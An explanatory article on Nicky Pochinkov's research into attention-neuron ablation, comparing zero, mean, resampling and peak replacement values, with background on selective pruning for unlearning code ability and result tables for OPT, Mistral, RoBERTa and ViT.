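# Nicky Pochinkov's research on neuron ablation and peak activation centering

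## Attention neurons, ablation and the pruning work behind the question

Peak ablation switches off a single neuron in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to measure what the neuron contributes. It replaces the neuron's output with the value the neuron takes most often, whereas researchers usually use zero or the neuron's average. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed the method and compared it with the two usual ones in three language models and one image classifier. All three researchers list themselves as independent, Nicky Pochinkov in Dublin and Ben Pasero and Skylar Shibayama in Seattle. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks, paid for the research. The team did the work in affiliation with AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together for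 AI safety projects. The short paper was published as late-breaking work at the World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Valletta, Malta, in July 2024.

### The residual stream and the attention neuron

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence the model holds a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. A 2022 post, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, sets the whole model out as a sum of this kind:

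$$\text{model}(x) = x + \text{attn}_0(x) + \text{mlp}_0\big(x + \text{attn}_0(x)\big) + \dots$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the start, $\text{attn}_0$ is the first attention layer and $\text{mlp}_0$ is the first feed-forward layer. Each later layer takes the total so far as its input, so a strange value in an early layer feeds into every layer after it.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each one consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the residual-stream vector at every position by three matrices to get a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $V$. How well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$ determines how much of $j$'s value ends up at $i$:

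$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{Q_i \cdot K_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} V_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so $z_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors. An output matrix $W_O$ then maps $z_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the result is added to the stream.

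An attention pre-out neuron ("attention neuron" below) is one coordinate of $z_i$, and its activation is the value at that coordinate. OPT-125M, a small model from Meta's OPT family, has vectors of 768 entries and 12 heads per layer, so it has 64 attention neurons per head and 9,216 across its 12 layers. Neuron $n$ affects the rest of the model only by adding $z_{i,n}\,w_n$ to the residual stream, where $w_n$ is the neuron's fixed column of $W_O$ and the input determines the coefficient $z_{i,n}$.

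Neurons in feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately, have an activation function such as ReLU. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so zero is a natural "off" state for these neurons. Attention neurons have no activation function. Their activations are weighted averages of values, which can be positive or negative, and the formula gives zero no special role.

The zero point of an attention neuron is partly a matter of convention. In OPT, the value vectors include a bias $b$ that is the same at every position. Since the attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to 1, the weighted average of the value vectors also includes $b$, so each neuron's activation is shifted by its entry of $b$ on every input. One could remove $b$ and add $W_O b$ to the layer's output bias instead. The model would compute the same function, but its attention neurons would have different activations, so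 setting a neuron to zero would be a different intervention with different damage. Setting the neuron to its mean or most common activation avoids this problem, because both values shift with the bias.

### What ablation is and what a constant costs

Ablating a neuron means overwriting its activation during a run so that it no longer carries information about the input. Measuring the effect of ablation is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. If a model gets worse at one task after the ablation but stays as good at the others, the neuron probably mattered for that task. But a badly chosen replacement value can itself harm performance, and this harm can be mistaken for evidence that the neuron was important.

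Researchers mostly measure the harm in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's most probable answer is the correct one; for a language model, the correct answer is the token that really comes next. Cross-entropy loss also counts how confident the model was. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to the correct answer:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t$$

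A correct token with a probability of 50% contributes 0.69 to the loss $L$, and one with a probability of 1% contributes 4.6. A lower loss is better. Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same if the correct token is still ranked first but by a smaller margin. Some of the pruning literature uses perplexity, which is $e^L$.

Now suppose a researcher sets neuron $n$ to a constant $c$ on every input. The neuron then always adds $c\,w_n$ to the residual stream. That vector no longer depends on anything, so the researcher can delete the neuron's weights and add the vector once, to the layer's output bias:

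$$b_O' = b_O + c\,w_n$$

The result is as small and as fast as a model without the neuron, except that if the layer has no output bias, as in some models, this adds a single vector per layer. Plain deletion is the special case $c = 0$, so there is no computational reason to prefer zero to any other constant. Resampling gives the neuron values it took on some other input. Those values vary from position to position, so resampling doesn't allow the same shortcut.

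People who shrink models for speed already use this trick with averages. In *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2023) remove whole input channels from the layers of Meta's LLaMA models. They multiply each removed channel's average activation by its weights and add the result to the layer as a bias. The averages come from a single pass over a sample of text. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) still uses the same step.

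### Pruning away the ability to code

Pochinkov came to the choice of constant through work on how to remove one ability from a language model without affecting the others. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* had described the ideal result as removing everything from an OPT model except the parts responsible for code, so that the model would produce code even when prompted with an extract from Shakespeare. Some layers in the post's experiments had similar outputs for texts of the same kind, such as machine learning papers, but this was not strong evidence for separate modules.

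In March 2023 Pochinkov posted first results from a more direct approach, which was to delete the neurons more active on code than on general text and see whether the model lost its coding ability first. Pochinkov devised a scale for this, on which 0 means that both abilities decline equally and 100 means a clean separation. OPT and Galactica, another family of models from Meta, scored about 65 to 75 at best. Separating Python from other code was much harder. Feed-forward neurons looked more specialised than attention neurons, which were also awkward to score. Most attention neurons had activations in a sharp peak around zero, but some clustered around another value, and a few had more than one cluster.

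Pochinkov then developed the method with Nandi Schoots of King's College London. They presented it in *Dissecting Large Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2023) at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) gives the full account. They call the method selective pruning and offer it as a form of machine unlearning, which means removing an ability from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

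Selective pruning needs two datasets, one for the ability to forget and one for the abilities to retain. In the main test the forget set was code from GitHub. The retain set was the Pile, a large public collection of text, with most of its code filtered out. Pochinkov and Schoots ran the model on a sample of each (100,000 next-token predictions) and computed how important each neuron was to each dataset. They tried four measures of importance: how often the activation is above zero, its mean absolute value, its root mean square, and its standard deviation. The mean absolute value worked most reliably, and they used it for most of their results:

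$$I_{\text{abs}}(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|, \qquad \text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A high score marks a neuron that is much more active on code than on other text. Pochinkov and Schoots delete the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, run the data through the pruned model, score the remaining neurons again, and repeat. They recompute the scores because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a deleted part. To delete a feed-forward neuron, they set its input weights, output weights and input bias to zero. For an attention neuron, they remove the matching row of the value matrix, its bias entry and the matching column of $W_O$. Both methods have the same effect as fixing the neuron's activation at zero.

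The method does separate the abilities to a fair degree. In the largest OPT model they tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy on code fell by about 80% while accuracy on the Pile fell by about 20%. If one accepts a loss of only 5% on the Pile, the loss on code is around 35%. To compare kinds of neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots took the widest gap between the two drops at any point over 50 pruning steps, in percentage points:

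| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

These figures are best cases, since each comes from the pruning step with the widest gap. In OPT-1.3B, the feed-forward neurons are more than twice as selective as the attention neurons. In Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, the two are equally selective. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the difference comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The developers of OPT and Galactica used dropout in the feed-forward layers, while Pythia's developers did not. This explanation remains a guess, because the comparison covers few models and they differ in many other ways.

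Attention neurons were still a better unit than whole attention heads. A stricter version of the test leaves out the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten. On this version, the widest gap in OPT-1.3B was 37.6 for attention neurons and 15.1 for heads. Removing attention neurons also worked well for some purposes. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 6.5% of the attention neurons and cut the share of its outputs that were toxic from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.0 to 18.5.

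Selective pruning did less well in later tests. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) used it on feed-forward neurons as a baseline in four models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. It removed school mathematics and kept Python coding. When it was used to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense, even after losing only 0.01% of the neurons. Li and colleagues attribute this to neurons that both skills share.

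Pochinkov and Schoots saw a similar collapse in LLaMA 2 7B. After two steps that each removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons, the model scored 0% on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and its perplexity rose above 100,000. This didn't happen when they pruned attention neurons alone. They suspect they had deleted a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which upset the normalisation step between layers. If such a neuron's activation is large on almost every input, setting it to zero moves it far from its usual value, and much of the damage could come from that change rather than from any lost skill. Nobody has shown this, but it would explain how removing so few neurons could do so much harm.

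### Zero as the default value

Selective pruning sets a pruned neuron's activation to zero, and its main importance measure, $I_{\text{abs}}$, is the activation's average distance from zero. $I_{\text{abs}}$ is therefore exactly the average amount by which pruning will change the activation. Pochinkov and Schoots justify both uses of zero by calling it "a default value for most activations". On their picture, a neuron's activation stays at zero unless the input contains something relevant.

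Both choices work badly for a neuron whose typical activation isn't near zero. Take an attention neuron whose activation is 0.50 on nearly all general text and 0.55 on code. Its score is about 1.1, which suggests that it isn't specific to code, although code is the only thing it responds to. Deleting it also shifts the residual stream by $-0.50\,w_n$ on ordinary text, where it carried no information. The neuron would have a very high score if its activation were measured from 0.50, and replacing its activation with 0.50 would change almost nothing on ordinary text. The standard deviation avoids the scoring problem because it doesn't depend on where zero is, but it was less reliable than the mean absolute value in their tests.

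Such neurons exist. In an appendix, Pochinkov and Schoots plot the activations of attention neurons in layer 2 of OPT-125M on the Pile, on the Pile without code, and on code alone. Most of the first hundred neurons in the layer peak at zero, and they write that "most (but not all)" can be modelled with a default of zero. One exception, at position 240, can have two peaks, which they treat mainly as a problem for statistics that assume a bell curve.

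Another appendix is closer to the later question. They write that setting a neuron to zero is the most obvious way to stop it from providing information, but that some non-zero activation might give better pruning results. They name the mean and resampling as the main alternatives, and they tried the mean. They recorded each neuron's average activation on the retain dataset, then adjusted the output bias to what it would be if the pruned neurons were stuck at those averages, which is the folding step described above. They report only that this did not work well in early testing on attention neurons.

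That is surprising, because An and colleagues found that the same compensation lowered the perplexity of a pruned LLaMA-7B, and that it helped more the more they pruned. The two findings may not conflict. An and colleagues remove the channels whose activations vary least (weighted by the size of the channel's outgoing weights), so an average is a good substitute for what they remove. Selective pruning picks neurons that are more active on code than on text, and an average may not be a good substitute for those. The goals also differ. An and colleagues want the pruned model to stay good at everything, whereas selective pruning succeeds only if the model gets worse at code, and a gentler replacement could easily preserve some coding ability along with the rest. The early test, reported in a single sentence, can't settle which of these explanations is right.

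Pochinkov and Schoots also tested whether pruning would work better with a different set of directions within each attention head. Attention neurons have no activation function, so the neurons within a head can be re-mixed, and the mixing undone in $W_O$, without changing what the model computes. They did this with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions. It didn't help pruning and may have slightly hurt it, so they kept the ordinary neurons as their units. The choice to set pruned neurons to zero remained the more promising thing to revisit, and in the ablation paper Pochinkov and colleagues say they want to question pruning masks that do this.

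*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) is a companion study to the ablation paper, posted on the same day. Pochinkov wrote it with two other independent researchers, with the same funding. The study applies selective pruning to Mistral 7B, a language model, and to an image classifier, and maps which neurons serve which subjects. For instance, removing neurons tied to medical papers from PubMed Central also made Mistral worse at exam questions on anatomy and clinical knowledge. The score is still a ratio of mean absolute activations, so it measures distance from zero. That is easier to defend here than it would be for attention neurons, since the study covers only feed-forward neurons, after the activation function. Even so, part of the overlap between subjects also appeared in untrained models with random weights, which suggests that the score picks up some structure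 that has little to do with learned skills.

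## How peak ablation chooses a neuron's replacement value

### A resting value and two kinds of harm

The model behind selective pruning assumes that neurons rest at zero. Pochinkov and colleagues keep most of that model but let the resting value differ between neurons. In their working model, each neuron has a default activation, typically near zero, when none of the features it responds to are present. When a feature appears, the activation moves away from the default in proportion to the feature's strength.

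Ablating such a neuron to a constant $c$ does harm in two ways. The model loses the information the neuron carried, and this costs the same for every constant, because no constant depends on the input. The constant can also push the residual stream out of its usual range. Pochinkov and colleagues describe this second harm as adding noise, and they expect it to grow as $c$ moves away from the default $d_n$. In symbols, the increase in loss is roughly

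$$\Delta L_n(c) \approx a_n + g(|c - d_n|), \qquad g(0) = 0$$

where $a_n$ is the cost of the lost information and $g$ is some increasing function. If this is right, the best constant is the default itself, and peak ablation is a way of estimating it.

The evidence for a default activation comes from histograms of neuron activations. As in the earlier pruning work, most attention neurons centre on zero, but a minority don't. The typical distribution is roughly symmetric, shaped like a bell curve or a sharper double-exponential peak. Pochinkov and colleagues show two exceptions from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. One neuron has two nonzero peaks, and the other has an irregular distribution. They don't report how large this minority is. Any advantage of peak ablation should come mainly from these neurons, because the mean and peak of a symmetric neuron centred on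 zero are both almost zero.

The rest of the working model is a hypothesis. A histogram shows which activations are common, but not which inputs produce them or how later layers respond. A common value could be a true resting value. For example, if a head puts nearly all its attention on the marker at the start of the text whenever no other token matches well, its neurons' activations will be close to that marker's value vector. But a common value could also carry information, as it would in a neuron that switches between two levels.

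Splitting the damage into two harms assumes less than it seems to, because one can always define "lost information" as the least damage any constant replacement does and "noise" as any damage beyond that. The substantive claims are that replacing the neuron's activation with its most common value does the least damage, and that damage grows steadily as the replacement moves away from that value.

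Pochinkov and colleagues argue that noise should matter because the residual stream has a limited width and typically grows exponentially in size from layer to layer, which can amplify noise. Growth alone doesn't show this, since a fixed shift becomes smaller relative to a growing stream. The noise grows only if later layers respond to it. They also cite the redundancy of many circuits as support. The main example is *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. When the researchers knocked out one attention layer, another attention layer increased its effect, and feed-forward layers that normally suppress the top answer did so less. In the middle layers, these reactions offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. This fits the idea that models can tolerate some noise, but it also means the damage from an ablation can understate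 how much information the component carried.

Older work on small networks gives the idea mixed support. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), the researchers warned that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably hurt performance drastically. They then found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage in image classifiers than setting them to their mean. These networks used ReLU, so zero may well have been the most common activation of many units. If so, the result fits the working model. However, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that the effect did not hold in general. The better constant seemed to depend on the activation function, the regularisation and the order of ablation. In networks trained on small images of digits and clothing, the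 mean was sometimes better in the first layer, while zero was usually better in the second.

### The four replacement rules

Let $z_n(x_1), \dots, z_n(x_N)$ be the activations of neuron $n$ at the $N$ positions of a dataset. Pochinkov and colleagues compare four rules:

| Rule | New activation of neuron $n$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_n(x_i)$ |
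| Resampling | $z_n(\tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is a different, randomised input |
| Peak ablation | $y_{k^*} + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$, the midpoint of the fullest histogram bin |

Other researchers define the mean differently. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples separately for each token position, so the replacement value varies with position but not with the text. By contrast, the formula in the table gives one number per neuron.

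*The Hydra Effect* calls resampling "probably the most principled" option in an appendix, because every replacement is a set of activations that really occurred. Zero is usually outside the normal range unless the developers trained the network with whole layers randomly switched off. Mean ablation averages the activations and measures the effect once, whereas resampling measures the effect of many different replacements and averages the effects.

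Researchers originally used resampling to study one specific task with a fixed prompt template, taking the replacement value from another prompt of the same kind. Pochinkov and colleagues use a looser form, taking replacements from the model's activations on random characters, random tokens or text generated by an OPT model, and for the image classifier, on random pixels. The model does produce these activations on random characters, but they aren't typical of its activations on ordinary text, so this version loses much of what makes resampling attractive in principle.

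### Finding the peak

Peak ablation finds its constant in five steps:

1. Run the model on the dataset and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Divide the range of activations into bins of width $\epsilon$, where bin $k$ covers the values from $y_k$ up to, but not including, $y_k + \epsilon$.
3. Count the activations in each bin.
4. Take the bin with the highest count, $k^*$.
5. Set the neuron to the midpoint of that bin, $y_{k^*} + \epsilon/2$, on every input.

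Pochinkov and colleagues call this "naive" peak ablation and do not give a value for the bin width $\epsilon$ in their text. If the bins are too narrow, each contains few activations, and which one is fullest may depend on chance. The midpoint of a bin that is too wide can be far from the true peak, and two separate peaks can fall in the same bin. A single width for the whole model may also suit some neurons and not others, since a width that works for a neuron ranging from −5 to 5 is too wide for one ranging from −0.05 to 0.05.

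Using the midpoint also adds a small error. If a neuron is exactly zero on most inputs and a bin starts at zero, peak ablation sets the neuron to $\epsilon/2$ instead of zero. This is harmless when $\epsilon$ is small compared with the neuron's range.

Finding a peak with a histogram takes more memory than computing a mean. A mean needs one running total per neuron, which is 9,216 numbers for the attention neurons of OPT-125M, while histograms with 1,000 bins per neuron need 9.2 million counts. Pochinkov and colleagues list more efficient ways to find peaks in larger models as future work.

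### When the peak is better than the mean

Suppose a neuron has ten recorded activations, seven of 1.0 and three of 5.0, and the bin width is 0.1. The mean is 2.2. The fullest bin runs from 1.0 to 1.1, so the peak value is its midpoint, 1.05. The table shows how far each rule moves the activation from its original value on average, assuming that resampling draws from the same ten values.

| Replacement | Average squared change | Average absolute change |
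|---|---|---|
| Mean (2.2) | 3.36 | 1.68 |
| Peak (1.05) | 4.68 | 1.22 |
| Zero | 8.20 | 2.20 |
| Resampling | 6.72 | 1.68 |

Replacing activations with their mean gives the smallest squared change, while replacing them with the peak gives the smallest absolute change. Peak ablation leaves seven of the ten activations almost untouched and moves the other three by 3.95. Mean ablation moves the seven by 1.2 and the three by 2.8. The mean is the better choice if one large shift does more harm than several moderate ones.

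The squared case is awkward for the working model. For any constant $c$, with $\bar{z}_n$ as the neuron's mean activation,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(z_n(x_i) - c\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(z_n) + (c - \bar{z}_n)^2$$

This has the same form as the working model, except that the central value is the mean instead of the peak: a penalty that is the same for every constant, plus one that grows with distance from the central value. The working model includes only the distance from the default and treats everything at the three active positions as lost information. But the constant affects those positions too, since 2.2 is closer to 5.0 than 1.05 is.

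The peak is therefore a good choice only if harm grows more slowly than the square of the change. If harm is proportional to the absolute change, the best constant is the median, which is 1.0 here, and the peak does well because it is close to the median. If harm levels off so quickly that the number of disturbed positions matters more than the size of each disturbance, the peak is the best choice.

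Both patterns are plausible. If harm is measured by how much the model's predictions change, it should grow roughly with the square of the shift when the shift is small, as smooth quantities do near their minimum. For large shifts, top-1 accuracy must level off because it counts all wrong answers equally, though cross-entropy loss can keep rising.

The mean has another advantage when a researcher ablates many neurons in a layer at once, because it leaves the layer's average output unchanged if the layer's inputs stay the same. Peak ablation shifts the average output by $(c - \bar{z}_n)\,w_n$ for each neuron, which is $-1.15\,w_n$ in the example. These shifts may cancel out or add up over hundreds of neurons.

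Neurons with two peaks are difficult for both rules. Suppose 55% of a neuron's activations are −1.0 and 45% are 1.0. The mean is −0.1, a value the neuron never takes. The peak value is −0.95, which is close to a real activation, but using it moves 45% of the activations by 1.95. The peak value is also unstable, because in a sample with the proportions reversed it changes to 1.05, while the mean only moves to 0.1.

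### What happens when the neurons are re-mixed

Peak ablation treats each neuron separately, so it matters whether individual neurons are the right units. As mentioned earlier, one can re-mix a head's neurons without changing what the model computes. To do so, one multiplies the value matrix $W_V$ by any invertible matrix $R$, which turns the head's vector $z$ into $z' = Rz$, and undoes this in the output matrix $W_O$:

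$$W_V' = R\,W_V, \qquad W_O' = W_O R^{-1}, \qquad W_O' z' = W_O R^{-1} R z = W_O z$$

The value bias, if there is one, also has to be multiplied by $R$. The attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so they stay the same. Each of the head's new neurons is a mixture of the old ones.

When a researcher ablates the whole head, re-mixing makes no difference under zero ablation, because $R \cdot 0 = 0$, or under mean ablation, because the mean of $Rz$ is $R$ times the mean of $z$. Under peak ablation, it can change the result. Suppose two neurons $u$ and $v$ are both 0 at 40% of positions, $u = 2$ and $v = 0$ at 30%, and $u = 0$ and $v = 2$ at the remaining 30%. Each neuron is 0 at 70% of positions, so both peaks are 0 (ignoring the half-bin error). If the neurons are re-mixed into their sum and difference, the sum is 2 at 60% of positions, so its peak is 2, and the peak of the difference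 is 0. Converting these peaks back to the original neurons gives $u = 1$ and $v = 1$, so the same head in the same model now has a different default, a combination of values that never occurs.

Zero has the opposite weakness, since its effect depends on where the value bias is stored, as in the earlier OPT example. Of the three constants, only the mean is unaffected by both kinds of rewriting. These comparisons apply when a researcher ablates a whole head. If a researcher ablates only some of its neurons, the result depends on the choice of coordinates under every rule, because the coordinates determine what gets removed.

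One could avoid the problem by finding the most common value of the head's whole vector, since the point of highest density does move with $R$. But a histogram in 64 dimensions with only ten bins per dimension has $10^{64}$ bins, far too many to fill. Finding each neuron's peak separately is easier to compute, but it is a good substitute only if the model's own neurons are a natural set of coordinates.

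In their pruning work, Pochinkov and Schoots re-factorised each attention head's value and output matrices. They multiplied $W_O$ by $W_V$ and split the product by singular value decomposition into $U S V^T$. They then dropped the empty dimensions, set the value matrix to $\sqrt{S}\,V^T$ and the output matrix to $U\sqrt{S}$, and adjusted the value bias to match. Performance stayed the same, as the algebra predicts. OPT-1.3B's accuracy on the Pile was 51.328% before and 51.331% after, and its loss was 2.522 both times. Galactica-1.3B's reported accuracy on the Pile rises by a full point, but its loss barely moves, so the accuracy figure may be a misprint.

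These coordinates didn't help pruning, which is weak evidence that the original neurons are at least as good. The evidence is weak because singular value decomposition is only one of infinitely many ways to re-mix a head, and small errors can rotate the directions it finds when their singular values are close together. The pruning also used zero as the replacement value, so the test doesn't show how peaks would behave in other coordinates.

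### Peak ablation and peak centering

The ablation paper's subtitle is "The Case for Peak Activation Centering", but its experiments test only ablation. Peak centering measures a neuron's activation relative to its peak $p_n$, as $z_n - p_n$, instead of relative to zero. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest in their discussion that this is potentially a natural method and could make interpretability work more fruitful. They don't use it to score neurons or to explain what any neuron does.

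Subtracting the peak from a neuron's activation centres it on the peak. Setting the centred activation to zero and adding the peak back gives peak ablation. Pochinkov's software library *taker* lets users set a masked neuron to an entry of a "centering vector" instead of zero. In a later version, the default sequence for attention neurons is to apply an offset, mask, replace and record activations, and then remove the offset. If the offset is minus the peak, this sequence peak-ablates the masked neurons and records peak-centred activations for the others.

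The ten-activation example shows how centering could fix the scoring problem described earlier. Suppose the seven activations of 1.0 come from general text and the three of 5.0 come from code. A second neuron has the same activations lowered by 1, so it is at 0 on general text and 4.0 on code. The two neurons carry the same information, and changing the biases turns one into the other. Selective pruning usually scores a neuron by the ratio of its mean absolute activation on code to that on general text. This score is 5 for the first neuron, but 4 divided by almost zero for the second, so the second is among the first to be pruned while the first may be kept. If activations are measured as distances from each neuron's peak, both neurons average 3.95 on code and 0.05 on general text, and both score 79.

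The score of 79 also depends on the bin width. The 0.05 is the half-bin error, so with a bin width of 0.01 the same neurons would score about 800. Real activations scatter around their peak, which limits this effect, but a ratio of distances from the peak is still much more sensitive to the bin width than peak ablation is.

Good results from peak ablation would only indirectly support peak centering. If setting neurons to their peaks does little damage to a model's performance, the peak is probably close to a neutral value, and distance from it is a sensible measure of activity. A direct test would repeat selective pruning with peak-centred scores and check whether the pruning separates code from general text better than before. Pochinkov and colleagues propose looking for better ways to recentre neurons and studying how neurons with unusual distributions differ from the symmetric majority.

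## What the experiment found in four models

### The design

Pochinkov and colleagues compared the replacement rules in four transformers. OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B are decoder models, which predict the next token from the tokens before it. RoBERTa Large fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides. ViT Base classifies images by splitting them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which it processes like tokens.

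For each model, they picked 10% of the attention neurons at random, replaced their activations using one of the rules, and measured top-1 accuracy and cross-entropy loss. They then ablated another 10% at a time until they had ablated every attention neuron. They repeated this with three random seeds, each giving a different selection of neurons. They always tested the language models on the same 100,000 tokens of the Pile, and ViT on the same 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

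Random selection suits the question because only the replacement value differs between the rules. In selective pruning, both the score and the replacement value depend on zero, so either could cause a bad result. The drawback is the scale of the damage. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 dimensions per head. It therefore has 131,072 attention neurons, and the 50% step overwrites 65,536 of them at once.

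The text sample is the same size as the one Pochinkov and Schoots had chosen for pruning after trying sizes from a thousand to a million. If the predictions are independent, an accuracy of around 50% has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points with 100,000 predictions and about 1.6 points with 1,000 images, so the ViT results are much less precise.

### The two decoder models

The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent. For the three constants, it also shows the spread over the three seeds. The last column shows the best resampling variant and the kind of input it used.

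| Model and share ablated | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 50% | 55.05 | 44.54 ± 0.19 | 42.39 ± 1.84 | 41.77 ± 2.76 | 29.90 (generated text) |
| Mistral, 50% | 60.05 | 51.30 ± 0.05 | 49.71 ± 0.70 | 48.03 ± 0.50 | 27.01 (random characters) |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.04 | 52.55 ± 1.27 | 51.10 ± 1.41 | 48.69 ± 3.75 | 24.83 (random tokens) |
| ViT, 50% | 80.32 | 47.72 ± 3.58 | 48.65 ± 5.38 | 48.65 ± 2.54 | 39.29 (random pixels) |
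| OPT, 90% | 55.05 | 12.81 ± 0.29 | 12.59 ± 0.39 | 11.05 ± 0.53 | 7.35 (random tokens) |
| Mistral, 90% | 60.05 | 11.70 ± 0.26 | 10.84 ± 0.32 | 9.53 ± 0.34 | 7.41 (random tokens) |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.04 | 6.37 ± 0.62 | 10.46 ± 0.22 | 11.20 ± 0.60 | 7.55 (random tokens) |
| ViT, 90% | 80.32 | 0.20 ± 0.00 | 0.17 ± 0.17 | 0.50 ± 0.37 | 0.37 (random pixels) |

Ablating half of Mistral's attention neurons lowers its accuracy from 60.05% to 51.30% when the neurons are set to their peak values, 49.71% when they are set to their means and 48.03% when they are set to zero. The drop with peak ablation is 8.75 points, about 15% smaller than the 10.34 points with mean ablation and 27% smaller than the 12.02 with zero ablation. In OPT, the drop with peak ablation is 10.51 points, 17% smaller than the 12.66 with mean ablation and 21% smaller than the 13.28 with zero ablation. Peak ablation also increases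 loss less than the other two methods. The increase in Mistral is 15% smaller than with mean ablation and 23% smaller than with zero ablation, and in OPT it is 19% and 27% smaller.

Replacing activations with any constant removes the same information, so at least 27% of Mistral's accuracy loss under zero ablation comes from the choice of zero, and would count as "noise" in the working model. The lost information accounts for at most the remaining 8.75 points, since some untried constant might do better than the peak.

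If harm were proportional to the squared change in activation, mean ablation should have done the least harm, as the earlier formula implies. In both decoder models, peak ablation did less harm than mean ablation, which suggests that large shifts at a few positions are less harmful than their squared size would predict.

By 90%, the advantage has nearly disappeared. In Mistral, peak centering avoids 2% of the accuracy drop under mean ablation and 4% of the drop under zero ablation. In OPT, it avoids 0.5% and 4%, respectively.

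Peak ablation also gives more consistent results, with accuracy at 50% in OPT varying by ±0.19 between seeds, against ±1.84 for mean ablation and ±2.76 for zero ablation. Perhaps a small number of unusual neurons cause much of the damage under mean and zero ablation, so the result depends on whether a seed selects them. Peak ablation would leave those neurons at their usual values, which would do little damage. This explanation fits the working model, but three seeds are too few to measure the spread well.

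Pochinkov and colleagues rank mean ablation second and zero ablation third for these models in their results, but call zero a close second in their discussion. Their numbers support the first ranking, since the mean beats zero in seven of the eight decoder comparisons, all except Mistral's loss at 90%. Mean ablation did better here than in Pochinkov and Schoots's early pruning test, which had a different aim.

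### Counting the winners

The table of losses below includes a column for uniform guessing, which gives every possible answer the same probability. With $K$ possible answers, the loss is always $\ln K$. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Jiang and colleagues give Mistral's vocabulary as 32,000 tokens. *RoBERTa* and *OPT*, documentation pages for Hugging Face's software library, list default vocabularies of 50,265 and 50,272 tokens.

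| Model and share ablated | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 50% | 2.24 | 2.93 ± 0.01 | 3.09 ± 0.14 | 3.19 ± 0.24 | 4.26 | 10.83 |
| Mistral, 50% | 1.89 | 2.35 ± 0.08 | 2.43 ± 0.07 | 2.49 ± 0.06 | 4.52 | 10.37 |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 3.75 | 5.00 ± 0.09 | 5.19 ± 0.03 | 5.33 ± 0.33 | 7.85 | 10.83 |
| ViT, 50% | 0.77 | 2.52 ± 0.23 | 2.47 ± 0.33 | 2.46 ± 0.17 | 3.22 | 6.91 |
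| OPT, 90% | 2.24 | 6.33 ± 0.04 | 6.35 ± 0.06 | 6.90 ± 0.10 | 7.80 | 10.83 |
| Mistral, 90% | 1.89 | 6.45 ± 0.03 | 6.87 ± 0.12 | 6.75 ± 0.04 | 7.25 | 10.37 |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 3.75 | 13.53 ± 0.81 | 13.31 ± 0.60 | 12.99 ± 0.54 | 11.32 | 10.83 |
| ViT, 90% | 0.77 | 7.10 ± 0.06 | 7.07 ± 0.04 | 6.99 ± 0.04 | 7.13 | 6.91 |

Four models, two shares (50% and 90%) and two metrics make 16 combinations. Peak ablation does best in ten of them: all eight for the decoder models and the two for RoBERTa at 50%. Zero ablation does best in four, three of them for ViT and the fourth for RoBERTa's accuracy at 90%. Zero and mean ablation tie on ViT's accuracy at 50%, and resampling from random tokens gives RoBERTa its lowest loss at 90%. Mean ablation is never the sole best method here, although Pochinkov and colleagues write in their abstract that each method can come out best.

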